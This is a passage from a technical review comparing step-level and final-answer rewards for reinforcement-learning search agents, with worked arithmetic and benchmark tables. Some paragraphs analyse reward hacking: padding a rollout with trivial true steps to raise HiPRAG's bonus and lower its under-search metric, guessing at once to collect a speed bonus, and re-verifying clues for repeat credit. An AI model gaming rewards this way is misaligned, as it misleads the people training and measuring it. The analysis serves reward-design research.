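The gate keeps GRPO from reinforcing a wrong answer for having good steps. Correct answers would earn more than wrong ones even without the gate, since at HiPRAG's usual weights a wrong answer could earn at most $0.2+0.4=0.6$ and a correct answer earns at least 0.8. But a wrong answer could still end up above the group's average. Suppose one of five rollouts is correct and has only good steps, for a reward of 1.4. A second is wrong but also has only good steps, so without the gate it earns 0.6, and the other three earn 0.2 each. The average is 0.52, so GRPO would reinforce the second rollout. With the gate, that rollout earns 0.2 and gets a negative advantage like the other three.

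However, a gate does not prevent exploitation in rollouts that succeed. HiPRAG's bonus depends on the proportion of good steps, so an agent can raise it by adding obvious true statements as extra steps. A correct rollout with three good steps out of four earns 1.30, and adding two such steps would raise the reward to $1+0.4\times\tfrac56\approx1.33$. The added steps would also lower the measured under-search rate, because they increase the number of steps without a search, which is the rate's denominator.

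GRASP gates only one of its rewards. The total is

$$R=R_A+0.7\,R_R+0.15\,R_S+0.15\,\frac{T-T_{\text{used}}}{T}\,\mathbf 1[R_A>0.5],$$

where $R_A$ is the F1 of the answer and $R_R$ is the reading reward. $R_S$ is 1 if both search tools have found a gold paragraph and 0 otherwise. The last term rewards finishing in fewer than the $T$ turns allowed, and the agent gets it only if its answer has an F1 above 0.5. Without that condition, the agent could collect the bonus for speed by guessing immediately.

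The reading and search rewards don't depend on a correct answer, so failed rollouts still provide a signal about evidence, but the answer gets less priority. Gandhi and colleagues argue that accuracy remains the main driver because the other rewards add up to at most 1, but the answer reward also has a maximum of 1. An answer with an F1 of 0.4 and perfect evidence gets 1.25, while an exact answer given immediately without any evidence gets less than 1.15. A designer who wants well-supported answers may accept this, though most other methods give only small bonuses.

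The agent still sometimes answered before finding the necessary evidence, and a lucky guess passes the gate. The speed bonus didn't make the agent especially quick either, and it settled at about eight tool calls per question. With a limit of ten turns, for example, an extra turn would reduce the reward by only 0.015, while reading the second of two gold paragraphs would add 0.23.

GRASP reached 53% exact match on HotpotQA, compared with 45% for a released Search-R1 agent. The two agents had different search tools and training, so the gap is weak evidence of the reward's effect. Neither Gandhi and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues compare training with and without the gate, so the case for gating rests on the arithmetic above.

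### What gating costs

A full gate discards information about the steps in failed rollouts, including good searches that final-answer rewards already penalise. With GRPO, it often discards the information in successful rollouts too. If only one rollout in a group is correct and the failures all earn the same reward, the size of the correct rollout's bonus doesn't affect the advantages, because standardising two distinct values removes the size of the gap between them. The bonus matters only when at least two rollouts are correct. The table shows how often that happens in groups of five, assuming every rollout follows the format.

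| Chance that a rollout is correct | None correct | One correct | Two or more correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| 30% | 17% | 36% | 47% |
| 50% | 3% | 16% | 81% |

A gated bonus can affect only 8% of the groups for questions that the agent gets right a tenth of the time, which are often the questions where it most needs to learn how to search. PPO does not standardise rewards within groups, so it can use the bonus from a single correct rollout, but the agent still learns nothing about steps from failed rollouts.

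HiPRAG's training curves suggest that, when the agent can already solve a fair number of questions, the gate mainly delays learning rather than preventing it. The 3-billion-parameter base model took longer than the instruct model to learn the required format, and so to earn the bonus, but it eventually reached a similar reward and slightly higher accuracy. The curves are weaker evidence about harder questions, where an agent may hardly ever pass the gate.

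Other methods keep the failed rollouts but still avoid reinforcing wrong answers. STAMP reduces the penalty on a useful search, though it still provides no signal for tied groups. The local version of evidence coverage adds credit only to the query tokens, so a good search in a failed rollout can become more probable while the wrong answer after it gets no extra credit. It therefore suits hard questions better than a gate does, provided the coverage annotations are reliable enough to identify the good searches.

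## Step rewards and final-answer rewards compared under equal conditions

Papers that introduce a step reward often compare their agent with agents that other groups trained on different questions or with a different search engine. Three studies kept most of these conditions the same and changed the reward or how the training update used it. Their results conflict. Rewarding an agent for retrieving a passage that contains the correct answer mostly lowered accuracy in a study from May 2025, but the same reward raised accuracy in one from October 2026.

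### A bonus for finding the answer and still getting it wrong

In their follow-up to Search-R1, Jin and colleagues began with the reward that combines exact match and correct format. They then added a bonus $\lambda_r$ for rollouts that ended in a wrong answer although a retrieved passage contained the reference answer:

$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{right answer, right format}\\ 1-\lambda_f & \text{right answer, wrong format}\\ \lambda_f+\lambda_r & \text{wrong answer, right format, answer retrieved}\\ \lambda_f & \text{wrong answer, right format, answer not retrieved}\\ 0 & \text{wrong answer, wrong format.}\end{cases}$$

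Jin and colleagues added the bonus to give failed rollouts some credit for good queries. They trained Qwen2.5 base models on Natural Questions and HotpotQA for up to 600 steps. They tried bonuses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and kept 0.1, which worked best. The table shows average exact match over the seven question sets.

| Model and algorithm | Without the bonus | With a bonus of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 0.389 | 0.340 |
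| 3B, GRPO | 0.382 | 0.385 |
| 7B, PPO | 0.434 | 0.419 |
| 7B, GRPO | 0.420 | 0.410 |

With the bonus, the smaller model trained with PPO did worse on all seven sets. The format reward alone had raised its average from 0.303 to 0.389, and the bonus undid more than half of that gain. The other three changes are small.

Jin and colleagues suggest the bonus is unnecessary because a query that finds the answer usually leads to a correct final answer, which the agent is already rewarded for. They also suggest the bonus may draw the agent away from search strategies it would otherwise learn. They did not test either explanation.

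Larger bonuses hurt more, perhaps because they reduce the extra reward for reading the retrieved passage correctly. For the 7-billion-parameter model, $\lambda_f$ was 0.4. Under the formula, once its agent has retrieved the answer, a wrong reply in the right format earns 0.4 with no bonus, 0.5 with a bonus of 0.1, and 0.9 with a bonus of 0.5. A correct reply earns 1 in all three cases, so the extra reward for a correct reading is 0.6, 0.5, and 0.1, respectively.

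### Four methods in the same code

Zhao and colleagues compared Search-R1, which rewards only the final answer, with GiGPO, IGPO and Tree-GRPO. They trained all four with GRPO on the same 9,000 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, with eight rollouts per question and at most four tool calls. The table gives average exact match on 4,125 test questions, with four attempts at each. The agents called the search engine using either the Hermes format or Search-R1's tags.

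| Model and format | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | 49.49 | 47.23 | 49.12 | 44.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | 45.20 | 44.58 | 33.77 | 41.81 |
| Qwen3-8B, tags | 42.40 | 45.44 | 42.87 | 44.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tags | 39.60 | 41.21 | 38.13 | 41.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, tags | 45.52 | 43.54 | 29.70 | 40.53 |

Search-R1, which uses a final-answer reward, averaged 44.4 across the five settings, the same as GiGPO, the best of the three step-level methods. Tree-GRPO averaged 42.6 and IGPO 38.7. Search-R1 led in three settings, but by only 0.4, 0.6 and 2.0 points, and trailed the best method in the other two by 3.0 and 1.7 points. The tool-call format often affected scores more than the choice of method did. Switching Qwen3-8B from tags to the Hermes format raised Search-R1's score by 7.1 points.

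IGPO's scores ranged from 29.70 to 49.12. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a base model uses its context too poorly for its answer probabilities to measure what a search contributed. That can't be the whole explanation, because IGPO also scored poorly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the Hermes format, and IG-Search, which also relies on answer probabilities, improved a smaller base model. The scores on individual question sets suggest that IGPO had trouble with questions that need more than one search. With the base model, it had the best score of the four methods on PopQA, where one lookup is usually enough, but only 6.90 on MuSiQue. This fits the earlier observation that it searched exactly once per question.

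The ranking also depends on the batch size. Zhao and colleagues varied the number of questions per batch while keeping the size of each update fixed, so the model learned from older rollouts when batches were larger. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with tags.

| Questions per batch | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 39.60 | 41.21 | 38.13 | 41.26 |
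| 64 | 44.93 | 43.26 | 42.56 | 38.25 |
| 128 | 44.87 | 40.32 | 39.70 | 40.54 |
| 256 | 40.50 | 41.64 | 37.63 | 40.00 |
| 512 | 39.50 | 39.65 | 37.43 | 39.66 |

Tree-GRPO came first with batches of 32 and last with batches of 64, while Search-R1 moved from third to first. The rankings show no steady trend with batch size, so some of these changes are probably chance variation between training runs. With Qwen3-8B and the Hermes format, Search-R1 led at all five batch sizes, which is better evidence for it than any single comparison.

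The limit on tool calls also changed which method scored higher. When Zhao and colleagues trained and tested Qwen3-8B with limits of 8, 16 and 32, IGPO scored 45.18, 42.21 and 44.89, while Search-R1 scored 44.29, 37.87 and 43.25. Both methods did better with the original limit of four, so these results show that IGPO lost less accuracy than Search-R1 at higher limits, but not that it made good use of the extra searches.

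Zhao and colleagues adjusted the learning rate for each method to prevent collapse, so the conditions were not perfectly equal. This was reasonable, because a single rate could have favoured one method.

### Repairing the document collection

The results above are from experiments with a repaired copy of Wikipedia. The usual 2018 copy lacked evidence for 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions, so Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents. They also trained Qwen3-8B with the original copy and tested every agent with both copies.

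| Method | Tested on repaired copy: trained on original → repaired | Tested on original copy: trained on original → repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.69 → 49.49 | 36.15 → 39.89 |
| GiGPO | 44.11 → 47.23 | 36.86 → 37.76 |
| IGPO | 43.70 → 49.12 | 36.44 → 40.54 |
| Tree-GRPO | 42.57 → 44.63 | 35.76 → 35.60 |

Training on the repaired copy raised scores by 2.1 to 5.8 points when the test also used that copy. The four methods still differed by 4.9 points after this training, so Zhao and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that the documents matter more than the training algorithm. The more useful finding is that after training on the original copy, all four methods scored within 1.5 points of one another, whichever copy the test used. Many earlier comparisons of step rewards used the original copy and may therefore have missed real differences.

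Zhao and colleagues also removed the 3,321 questions from training, and Search-R1 then scored about 46 with either copy. So roughly 2.3 points of its 5.8-point gain from the repair came from no longer training on questions without evidence, and the rest came from being able to learn from those questions properly.

### Crediting evidence on purpose-built questions

Huang and colleagues, who developed the evidence coverage score, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on their 14,000 annotated questions, whose supporting passages are all in the collection that the agent searches. They trained all agents with GRPO for the same number of steps, with answer F1 as the final-answer reward and five rollouts per question. They reported results from the last checkpoint instead of choosing the best one.

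The experiments used coverage, prerequisite coverage and answer match as step rewards in two ways. One added the reward to the rollout's total with a weight of 0.25, and the other gave it as local credit to the query that earned it. The table shows averages over 3,197 questions from the usual seven sets.

| Step reward | F1, added to total | F1, local credit | Exact match, added to total | Exact match, local credit |
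|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 | 41.19 | 42.63 |
| Prerequisite coverage | 52.82 | 52.96 | 41.54 | 41.41 |
| Answer match | 52.66 | 53.51 | 41.29 | 41.82 |

Every version improved on training with only the final-answer reward, which gave 51.25 F1 and 39.22% exact match. Local coverage credit raised F1 by 3.1 points overall, by 4.8 on multi-hop questions and by 1.2 on the others. The overall gain stays between 2.6 and 3.5 points if any single question set is left out.

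Local answer match achieved nearly three quarters of this gain without annotated passages, which makes it attractive where only reference answers are available. It scored lower than coverage on multi-hop questions (49.33 versus 51.07) and slightly higher on the others.

Huang and colleagues emphasise that local credit beats adding the score to the total for all three signals, but on exact match it does so for only two, and the difference is substantial only for coverage. The two versions also changed the model by different amounts, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a comparison at matched strength to separate the effect of strength from that of placement. They also used the seven question sets to make development decisions, so the reported gains may be somewhat optimistic.

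### Shuffling the credit and limiting it to tied groups

Huang and colleagues tested whether local credit helps simply because it gives queries larger or more varied updates. They shuffled the credits among searches at the same position in different rollouts of a question, so the amounts stayed the same but often went to the wrong searches.

| Local credit | Coverage, F1 | Answer match, F1 |
|---|---|---|
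| On the search that earned it | 54.34 | 53.51 |
| Shuffled | 52.22 | 50.39 |
| In tied groups only | 52.07 | 51.32 |
| In untied groups only | 54.02 | 52.07 |

Shuffling removed about two thirds of the gain from coverage and all of the gain from answer match. With answer match shuffled, the agent scored 50.39, below the 51.25 of the agent trained only on final answers. This is good evidence that the information about individual searches matters.

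The shuffle test probably understates how much it matters which search receives which credit. A random shuffle leaves one credit in its original place on average, and several searches in a group often have similar credits, so exchanging them changes little. That may be why shuffled coverage credit still scored a point above the final-answer reward, though the difference could also be due to chance.

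Most of the benefit of coverage credit came from groups where the final answers already provided a signal, even though a common argument for step rewards is that they provide one in tied groups. In the last two rows, limiting the credit to tied groups removed most of its benefit, while limiting it to untied groups lowered the score by only 0.3 points.

However, the rollouts in a tied group often found the same evidence too. In the saved rollouts described earlier, prerequisite coverage and answer match each differed between rollouts in fewer than a fifth of the tied groups. Limiting the credit to tied groups therefore also greatly reduced the total, and Huang and colleagues did not scale up what remained. Their experiment doesn't show whether credit in a tied group is less useful than the same amount elsewhere.

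### More evidence, but little sign of better use

Huang and colleagues then ran the agents on 1,200 annotated questions that they had kept out of training. Local coverage credit raised average coverage from 27.5% to 32.0%. The agent found none of the evidence on 551 questions, down from 616, and all of it on 167, up from 142. The agents made almost the same number of searches, 2.45 per question with final-answer rewards and 2.55 with coverage credit, so most of the improvement seems to come from better queries.

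For example, on the question about the historian Robert Rosenstone, the agent trained on final answers shortened the question to keywords and found him only on its third search, after two that returned other historians. The agent trained with coverage credit kept the phrase about the relationship between history and visual media and found him on its first search.

When the two agents had found the same share of the evidence, their answers had similar F1 scores. Coverage credit therefore seems to have improved how the agent searches but not how it reads what it finds, as one would expect when the credit goes only to query tokens. The comparison is rough, because the questions at a given level of coverage differ between the two agents. Some of the improvement in coverage may also come from familiar material, since 507 of the 1,200 questions share evidence with the training set.

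### Why the answer string helped in one study and hurt in another

Jin and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both rewarded agents for retrieving text that contains the answer. *Search and Refine During Think* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar reward in AutoRefine, the method IG-Search builds on. The agent earns 0.1 if its notes on the search results contain the reference answer but its own answer shares no words with the reference.

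| | Jin and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the answer must appear | Retrieved passages | The agent's notes | Retrieved passages |
| When the agent earns the reward | After a wrong answer | After a wrong answer | After any answer |
| Algorithm | PPO and GRPO | GRPO | GRPO |
| Starting model | Qwen2.5 base, 3B and 7B | Qwen2.5-3B, base and instruct | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
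| Training questions | Natural Questions and HotpotQA | Natural Questions and HotpotQA | 14,000 generated questions |
| Change in average exact match | −4.9 to +0.3 points | +2.9 (base), +3.6 (instruct) | +2.1 (added to total), +2.6 (local) |

Jin and colleagues' bonus goes only to rollouts with wrong answers, so it narrows the gap between right and wrong answers. This is a plausible reason for the harm, but AutoRefine's reward has the same feature, at the same size, and it helped. A worked example also suggests that the effect is small under GRPO. Suppose one of five rollouts is right, all five follow the format, and $\lambda_f$ is 0.2. The right rollout and two of the wrong ones retrieved the answer. The advantages are as follows.

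| Rollout | No bonus | 0.1 after a wrong answer | 0.1 after any answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1.79 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Wrong, answer retrieved | −0.45 | −0.29 | −0.31 |
| Wrong, answer not retrieved | −0.45 | −0.59 | −0.57 |

The last two columns are almost the same. The rules differ more when all the answers in a group are equally good and at least partly right, because then only a reward given after any answer, right or wrong, can favour the rollouts that retrieved the correct answer. In Huang and colleagues' saved sample of 768 groups, only 14 groups of this kind had rollouts that differed in answer match. Rewarding only failures is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement by itself, at least for GRPO with a small bonus.

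Huang and colleagues' answer-match reward helped even when they added it to the total reward, as Jin and colleagues did. Crediting it to individual steps instead increased the gain in exact match by only another half a point, so where the reward is applied can't explain why Jin and colleagues found harm and Huang and colleagues found a benefit.

Separate credit for each turn can still matter a great deal elsewhere, as in the MT-GRPO experiment described earlier. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the MT-GRPO paper, reports that it also made training steadier over ten runs.

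The PPO experiments by Wei and colleagues are weaker evidence about placement. With Qwen2.5-7B, the agent trained on a judge model's scores for each turn reached an average exact match of 0.447, compared with 0.432 for the agent trained on final answers alone. Formatting may explain part of this gain, since 99.9% of the first agent's rollouts had the correct format, compared with 89.5% of the second's. For PPO with a single total reward, Wei and colleagues copied the results of Jin and colleagues, who used the answer-string bonus instead of a judge, so that agent differs from the judge-trained one in both signal and placement. Wei and colleagues also list its average as 0.429, although the seven scores they copied average 0.419.

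**Algorithm.** The largest loss in Jin and colleagues' study came with PPO, which Huang and colleagues did not use. The two studies disagree less when the comparison includes only GRPO with the reward added to the total, where the changes were −1.0 and +0.3 points in one study and +2.1 in the other. When a run became unstable, Jin and colleagues reported its last checkpoint before collapse. An early collapse could explain the PPO result for the smaller model, but they don't say which runs collapsed.

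**Starting model.** A base model has to learn how to call the search engine, whereas Qwen3-4B-Instruct already knew a tool-call format and could therefore benefit more from feedback about its queries. But AutoRefine's reward helped a base model almost as much as an instruct model, so a base model can benefit too. Nobody has tested Jin and colleagues' exact bonus on an instruct model.

**Questions and documents.** The answer string is probably a cleaner signal on Huang and colleagues' questions, which all begin with "What is the name of". Their answers are therefore mostly names, which seldom appear in unrelated passages. HotpotQA includes yes-or-no questions, and a simple search for the string "no" also matches "known" and "north". Jin and colleagues also used the 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which lacks some of HotpotQA's evidence.

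AutoRefine used the same questions and documents, but its notes are 100–200 tokens long, while the retrieved passages are at least 600, so accidental matches are less likely. Its reward also requires the agent to pick out the answer, so it trains reading as well as searching. Shi and colleagues found that, with the base model, the reward made the notes contain the answer about 20% more often.

A noisier signal in Jin and colleagues' study therefore seems the most likely explanation, but the two studies used different starting models, questions and documents. Training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Natural Questions and HotpotQA with Huang and colleagues' answer-match reward would separate the effect of the starting model from the effects of the questions and documents.

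### Chance and model size

Neither Jin and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report repeated training runs for these comparisons. Zhao and colleagues averaged four attempts at each test question, which reduces noise from testing but not from training.

Three runs of AutoRefine in the IG-Search experiments had a standard deviation of 0.8 points in average exact match, which gives a rough idea of how much results vary between runs. If other methods vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, and differences below about 2.3 points could easily be chance. Three of Jin and colleagues' four changes fall below that threshold, as do most of Zhao and colleagues' gaps between Search-R1 and GiGPO. Huang and colleagues' gains of 2.0 to 2.3 points from adding a score to the total are borderline. The 3.4-point gain from local coverage credit is more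 convincing. However, Zhao and colleagues' batch-size results suggest that the true variation may be larger than this estimate.

All the models in these comparisons have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. A larger model may already write good queries, so it would learn less from a step reward. It may also score its own searches more reliably, which would make rewards like IGPO's more useful. Jin and colleagues trained models with up to 32 billion parameters in other experiments, but they tested the retrieval bonus only at 3 and 7 billion.

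## Step rewards for long searches on the open web

Most of the agents compared so far make a few searches, usually in a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Some questions need dozens of searches and page visits on the live web. Nobody can list in advance every page there that states a given fact, pages change or disappear, and different series of searches may lead to the same answer.

The rollouts are also much longer. For *Step-Level Self-Distilled Policy Optimization for Deep Search Agents*, Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2026) collected attempts at such questions by the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. Correct attempts averaged 20.5 tool calls and failed ones 65.5, so a single bad score for a failed attempt applies to many steps, both good and bad.

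### BrowseComp

The usual test for these agents is BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025. It has 1,266 questions with short answers that are easy to verify but hard to find, according to Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* page. BrowseComp-ZH is a Chinese counterpart.

The best models now answer about nine in ten of the English questions. In its September 2026 announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported 91.5% for that model, 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Steel.dev's October ranking lists four GPT-5.6 Sol agents working in parallel first, at 92.2%, although its notes include a score of 93.3% for a group of Claude Mythos 5 agents. Among models with downloadable weights, Kimi K3 scores 91.2% and AREX-2, with only 27 billion parameters, scores 84.0%. These scores are for whole systems. AREX-2, for example, could take up to 1,500 turns per question.

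The agents in the step-reward experiments have 4 to 30 billion parameters, and most score between 5% and 43%. The results may not carry over to agents that already search well.

Two groups that test on the live web may also get different pages for the same query. Tevatron's *BrowseComp-Plus Leaderboard* avoids this by using a fixed collection of documents, some of which people have verified as relevant. The experiments below did not use it.

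### Evidence recorded when the question was written

Developers often generate training questions for these agents from linked facts and then replace the names with vague descriptions. They therefore know which facts lead to the answer, even if they don't know which pages an agent will find them on.

In one such question, from *EG-GRPO* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the agent must name the journal that published a writer's research on African literature containing the word "polyphony". The question also includes clues about a tour that ended in the year a film about a US president came out. The seven recorded facts include the end of the Carpe Diem Tour in 2012, the release of *Lincoln* that year, and Ken Walibora's publication in *Research in African Literatures*. But an agent could find the journal by searching for "polyphony" and African literature, without learning about the tour.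 It would then have the right answer but only three of the seven facts.

This seems to be common. On 320 training questions, correct rollouts found a median of 42% of the recorded facts, compared with 26% for failed ones. Finding more facts is therefore a sign of progress, but a rollout that misses some hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

Two earlier methods use such records to score the whole rollout. E-GRPO rewards the agent for the share of recorded entities it identified, so near misses score higher than complete failures. CaRR splits the question into single facts and has a judge model check whether the cited pages support them. Its training algorithm, C-GRPO, combines this score with the answer's correctness. Both methods give more information than a right-or-wrong score, but they still give every step in a rollout the same credit.

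In **STAMP**, Xu and colleagues reward individual steps for finding evidence. After a rollout ends, GPT-5.1 checks whether the pages cited in the answer support the hidden entities and the relations between them. A relation counts only if the cited pages also support both of its entities. Each supported entity or relation is worth 0.03, split equally among the pages that support it. Each page's share goes to the step whose results first contained its address, and no step can receive more than 0.10.

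If one search exposes the only page supporting a hidden entity and one of its relations, that search earns 0.06. STAMP's sign-preserving rule then raises the search's advantage from 1.5 to 1.59 in a successful rollout, or from −0.5 to −0.47 in a failed one. Xu and colleagues credit the search that found the page rather than the later visit that read it, because they consider writing good queries the main bottleneck. A rollout that runs out of room before answering cites nothing, so none of its steps earn credit.

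Relations seem to be more informative than entities in the record. Rollouts with no target evidence were right 18.0% of the time, those that had found only entities 30.8%, and those with a verified relation 69.1%. Useful steps in failed rollouts were rare, at 7.0%. That is far below the earlier estimate that nearly half of the searches GRPO penalizes are helpful, partly because STAMP counts only evidence that the agent cites.

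**EG-GRPO**, by Luo and colleagues, uses a judge model, Qwen-Flash, to find the earliest collected search result that supports each of the $K$ recorded facts. For each fact, the step that returned that result earns $1/K$, whether or not the agent cites the page. Each step's return is its own reward plus all later rewards, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step.

EG-GRPO then compares the returns of steps that began with the same set of known facts. GiGPO also compares actions from matching states, but a set of known facts is much easier to match than a long search history. If too few steps share the same set, EG-GRPO compares steps with the same number of known facts, and if there are still too few, it compares all steps for the question. It then adds half of the resulting step advantage to the rollout's usual GRPO advantage.

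For example, suppose a question has seven recorded facts and four steps start before the agent has found any of them. One step finds two facts, the others find none, and no rollout finds anything later. The returns are 2/7, 0, 0 and 0, which standardise to 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. If the step that found the two facts belongs to a failed rollout with an advantage of −0.5, its new advantage is $-0.5+0.5\times1.5=0.25$. Training now reinforces that step, which would never happen under STAMP.

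Discounted returns also give credit to earlier searches, even useless ones. A useless search just before the good one would have a return of $0.95\times2/7\approx0.27$, almost as high as the good search's 0.29. Because the useless search found nothing, both searches start from the same known facts, so EG-GRPO compares them with each other and gives them nearly equal credit.

**SAPO.** Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory Rewards*, use the record as a map. They draw the entities as a graph and score each one by its distance $d$, in links, from the answer:

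$$c(v)=2^{-d(v,\,\text{answer})}.$$

If the question is where the director of *Inception* was born, finding Christopher Nolan earns 1/2, because he is one link from London. An entity earns its score when it first appears in the search results, and again when the agent first mentions it in its reasoning. SAPO standardises these rewards within each rollout and limits them to between −1 and 1. It then uses them to scale the rollout's advantage by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5, so, like STAMP, it cannot reverse the advantage's sign.

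Distance from the answer can be a poor measure of progress. One question in Liu and colleagues' development set asks for a roofing material "used for waterproofing and decoration" that dates from the year a South American football team was founded. In the question's graph, the phrase "waterproofing and decoration" is one link from the answer, asphalt shingle, while Argentina's national team is two links away. Search results that repeat the question's wording could therefore earn 1/2, while identifying the team could earn only 1/4. STAMP excludes entities named in the question, but SAPO's published description includes no such rule.

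### Evidence recovered from the answer

Many question sets contain only questions and answers, without the intermediate facts that connect them. *ABSeeker* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) recovers these facts by giving DeepSeek-V4-Flash a question and its answer and having it search the web. For a question whose answer is the skincare brand CeraVe, the model found six clues, including the ingredient ceramides, L'Oréal's purchase of the brand, and L'Oréal's founder Eugène Schueller, who graduated in 1904.

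The same model then scores every step. Each starts at 1, and the total must stay between 0 and 2.

| What the step does | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Finds or verifies a correct clue | +0.8 |
| Rules out a wrong candidate | +0.4 |
| Dismisses a correct clue | −0.8 |
| Gives the right answer | +1.0 |
| Gives a wrong answer | −1.0 |

In one failed rollout on the CeraVe question, the agent linked ceramides to the brand at step 22, which scored 1.8. At step 35, it verified two clues and scored the maximum of 2. At step 56, it abandoned the brand for a wrong candidate and scored 0.2, and its final answer scored 0.

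Lu and colleagues use the scores in both imitation learning and reinforcement learning. The agent first learns to imitate collected rollouts, with each step weighted by $2\sigma(2(r-1))$, where $r$ is its score and $\sigma$ the logistic function. A step scoring 1.8 gets a weight of about 1.66, and one scoring 0.2 gets 0.34. The agent can therefore learn from good steps in failed rollouts. In reinforcement learning, the standardised scores replace GRPO's final-answer advantage, with a discount of 0.25 per step.

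With such a steep discount, a score five steps later counts for only $0.25^5\approx0.001$ of its value. The correctness of the final answer therefore has almost no direct effect on most of a long search, and the agent depends heavily on the clues and the scorer. Lu and colleagues write that their method suppresses redundant actions, but the rubric has no penalty for repetition, and verifying the same clue again could earn another 0.8.

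**Self-distillation.** Wu, Kuang and colleagues also start from the answer, but their method, Step-Level Self-Distilled Policy Optimization (SSPO), has no judge that scores steps. DeepSeek-V3.2 collects short pieces of evidence for each question, 5.24 on average. A copy of the agent, the teacher, reads this evidence and the agent's wrong answer, then computes how probable it finds each step the agent took. In a failed rollout with a negative advantage, the weight on a step is

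$$w=\min\Big(\frac{P_{\text{agent}}}{P_{\text{teacher}}},\ 1.2\Big).$$

If the teacher assigns a step twice the probability that the agent does, the penalty halves, from −0.5 to −0.25. If the teacher assigns it half the probability, the penalty grows to the limit of −0.6. Rollouts with correct answers keep their usual advantages.

The probabilities cover the whole step and are not averaged per token, so small differences add up. If the teacher's log-probability is higher by 0.01 per token over 300 tokens, the weight falls to $e^{-3}\approx0.05$. Many steps probably get either almost no penalty or the maximum.

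In one rollout, the teacher reduced the penalty for a search that checked whether a particular employee of the company ERNI worked in medical technology. It increased the penalty for a step with four overlapping queries about the company and a conference.

Training the agent to imitate the teacher directly worked badly. When given the evidence, the model needed only 3.5 steps per question instead of 17.7, so the agent learned to stop searching too soon. After 50 training steps, direct imitation scored 11.8% on a subset of BrowseComp, compared with 12.8% for GRPO and 14.5% for SSPO. Weighting individual tokens instead of whole steps also scored 11.8%.

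### Results against final-answer rewards

Each comparison below uses the same starting model and training questions for both rewards. Scores are percentages, with the final-answer GRPO score to the left of each arrow.

| Method | Base model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAMP | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 18.9 → 20.9 | 30.8 → 36.3 |
| EG-GRPO | Qwen3-4B | 6.7 → 8.0 | 16.7 → 23.5 |
| EG-GRPO | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.3 → 11.1 | 22.4 → 26.1 |
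| ABSeeker | Qwen3.5-4B | 33.5 → 37.3 | 36.3 → 39.1 |
| SAPO | Qwen3-8B | 4.3 → 4.9 | 19.7 → 22.2 |
| SAPO, 64K-token limit in tests | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 34.2 → 37.3 | 33.9 → 39.8 |
| SAPO, 128K-token limit in tests | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14.9 → 42.8 | 33.2 → 45.7 |
| SSPO | Qwen3-8B | 13.6 → 15.7 | Not tested |

SAPO's 27.9-point gain over GRPO on BrowseComp is misleading. Both agents trained with at most 64,000 tokens of context, and the GRPO agent got much worse when the test allowed 128,000. When the test kept the 64,000-token limit, SAPO led by 3.1 points. Handling longer searches better would be a real advantage for SAPO, but the result comes from a single run. The agents also used the developers' own search engine and could not open pages.

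The other BrowseComp gains range from 0.6 to 3.8 points. With 1,266 questions and one attempt at each, the difference between two agents' scores has a standard error of about 1 point when scores are near 7%, and 1.6 points when they are near 20%, from chance in the test alone. Several of these gains are therefore weak evidence on their own. All of them are positive, which is more encouraging, although each group tested its own method.

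STAMP's results also suggest that accuracy varies a lot between training runs. With each piece of evidence worth 0.01 instead of 0.03, BrowseComp accuracy was 17.8%, and with the cap lowered from 0.10 to 0.05, it was 17.9%. Both are below GRPO's 18.9%, although smaller credits make STAMP more like GRPO, so one would expect scores between 18.9% and 20.9%.

Luo and colleagues retested STAMP with their own data and the same 30-billion-parameter base model, and it gained only 0.5 points on BrowseComp. They also compared it with C-GRPO, which gives every step the same credit. Over five question sets, STAMP averaged 28.2% with the smaller model, against 28.6% for C-GRPO, and 32.7% with the larger, against 32.5%. In these tests, tracing evidence to individual steps had no clear benefit over scoring the evidence for the whole rollout. Xu and colleagues had found a much bigger lead for STAMP with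 the same larger base model, 3.1 points overall.

In Luo and colleagues' tests, EG-GRPO averaged 32.3% with the smaller model and 34.3% with the larger, compared with 27.3% and 30.6% for GRPO. Its largest gain, 11.1 points, was on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks. Matching steps by known facts contributed little. The smaller model still averaged 31.6% when training compared all steps for a question, regardless of what the agent already knew. It averaged 30.1% when training used only exact matches, probably because too few steps had one.

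EG-GRPO also changed how long the agent searched. The number of tool calls fell sharply during GRPO training but more slowly with EG-GRPO. During EG-GRPO training, the agent also found a growing share of the recorded facts.

### Checking the evidence and paying for it

| Method | Check of the step credit | Extra cost in training |
|---|---|---|
| STAMP | People agreed with the judge on 96.0% of entities and 97.3% of relations, from 200 rollouts | GPT-5.1 calls after each rollout, time not reported |
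| EG-GRPO | People agreed on 61 of 67 facts and on 63 of 67 first sources, from 10 rollouts | Qwen-Flash reads each rollout, time not reported |
| ABSeeker | No human check reported | One scoring call per step |
| SAPO | No human check reported | About 1% more time per training step, plus building the graphs |
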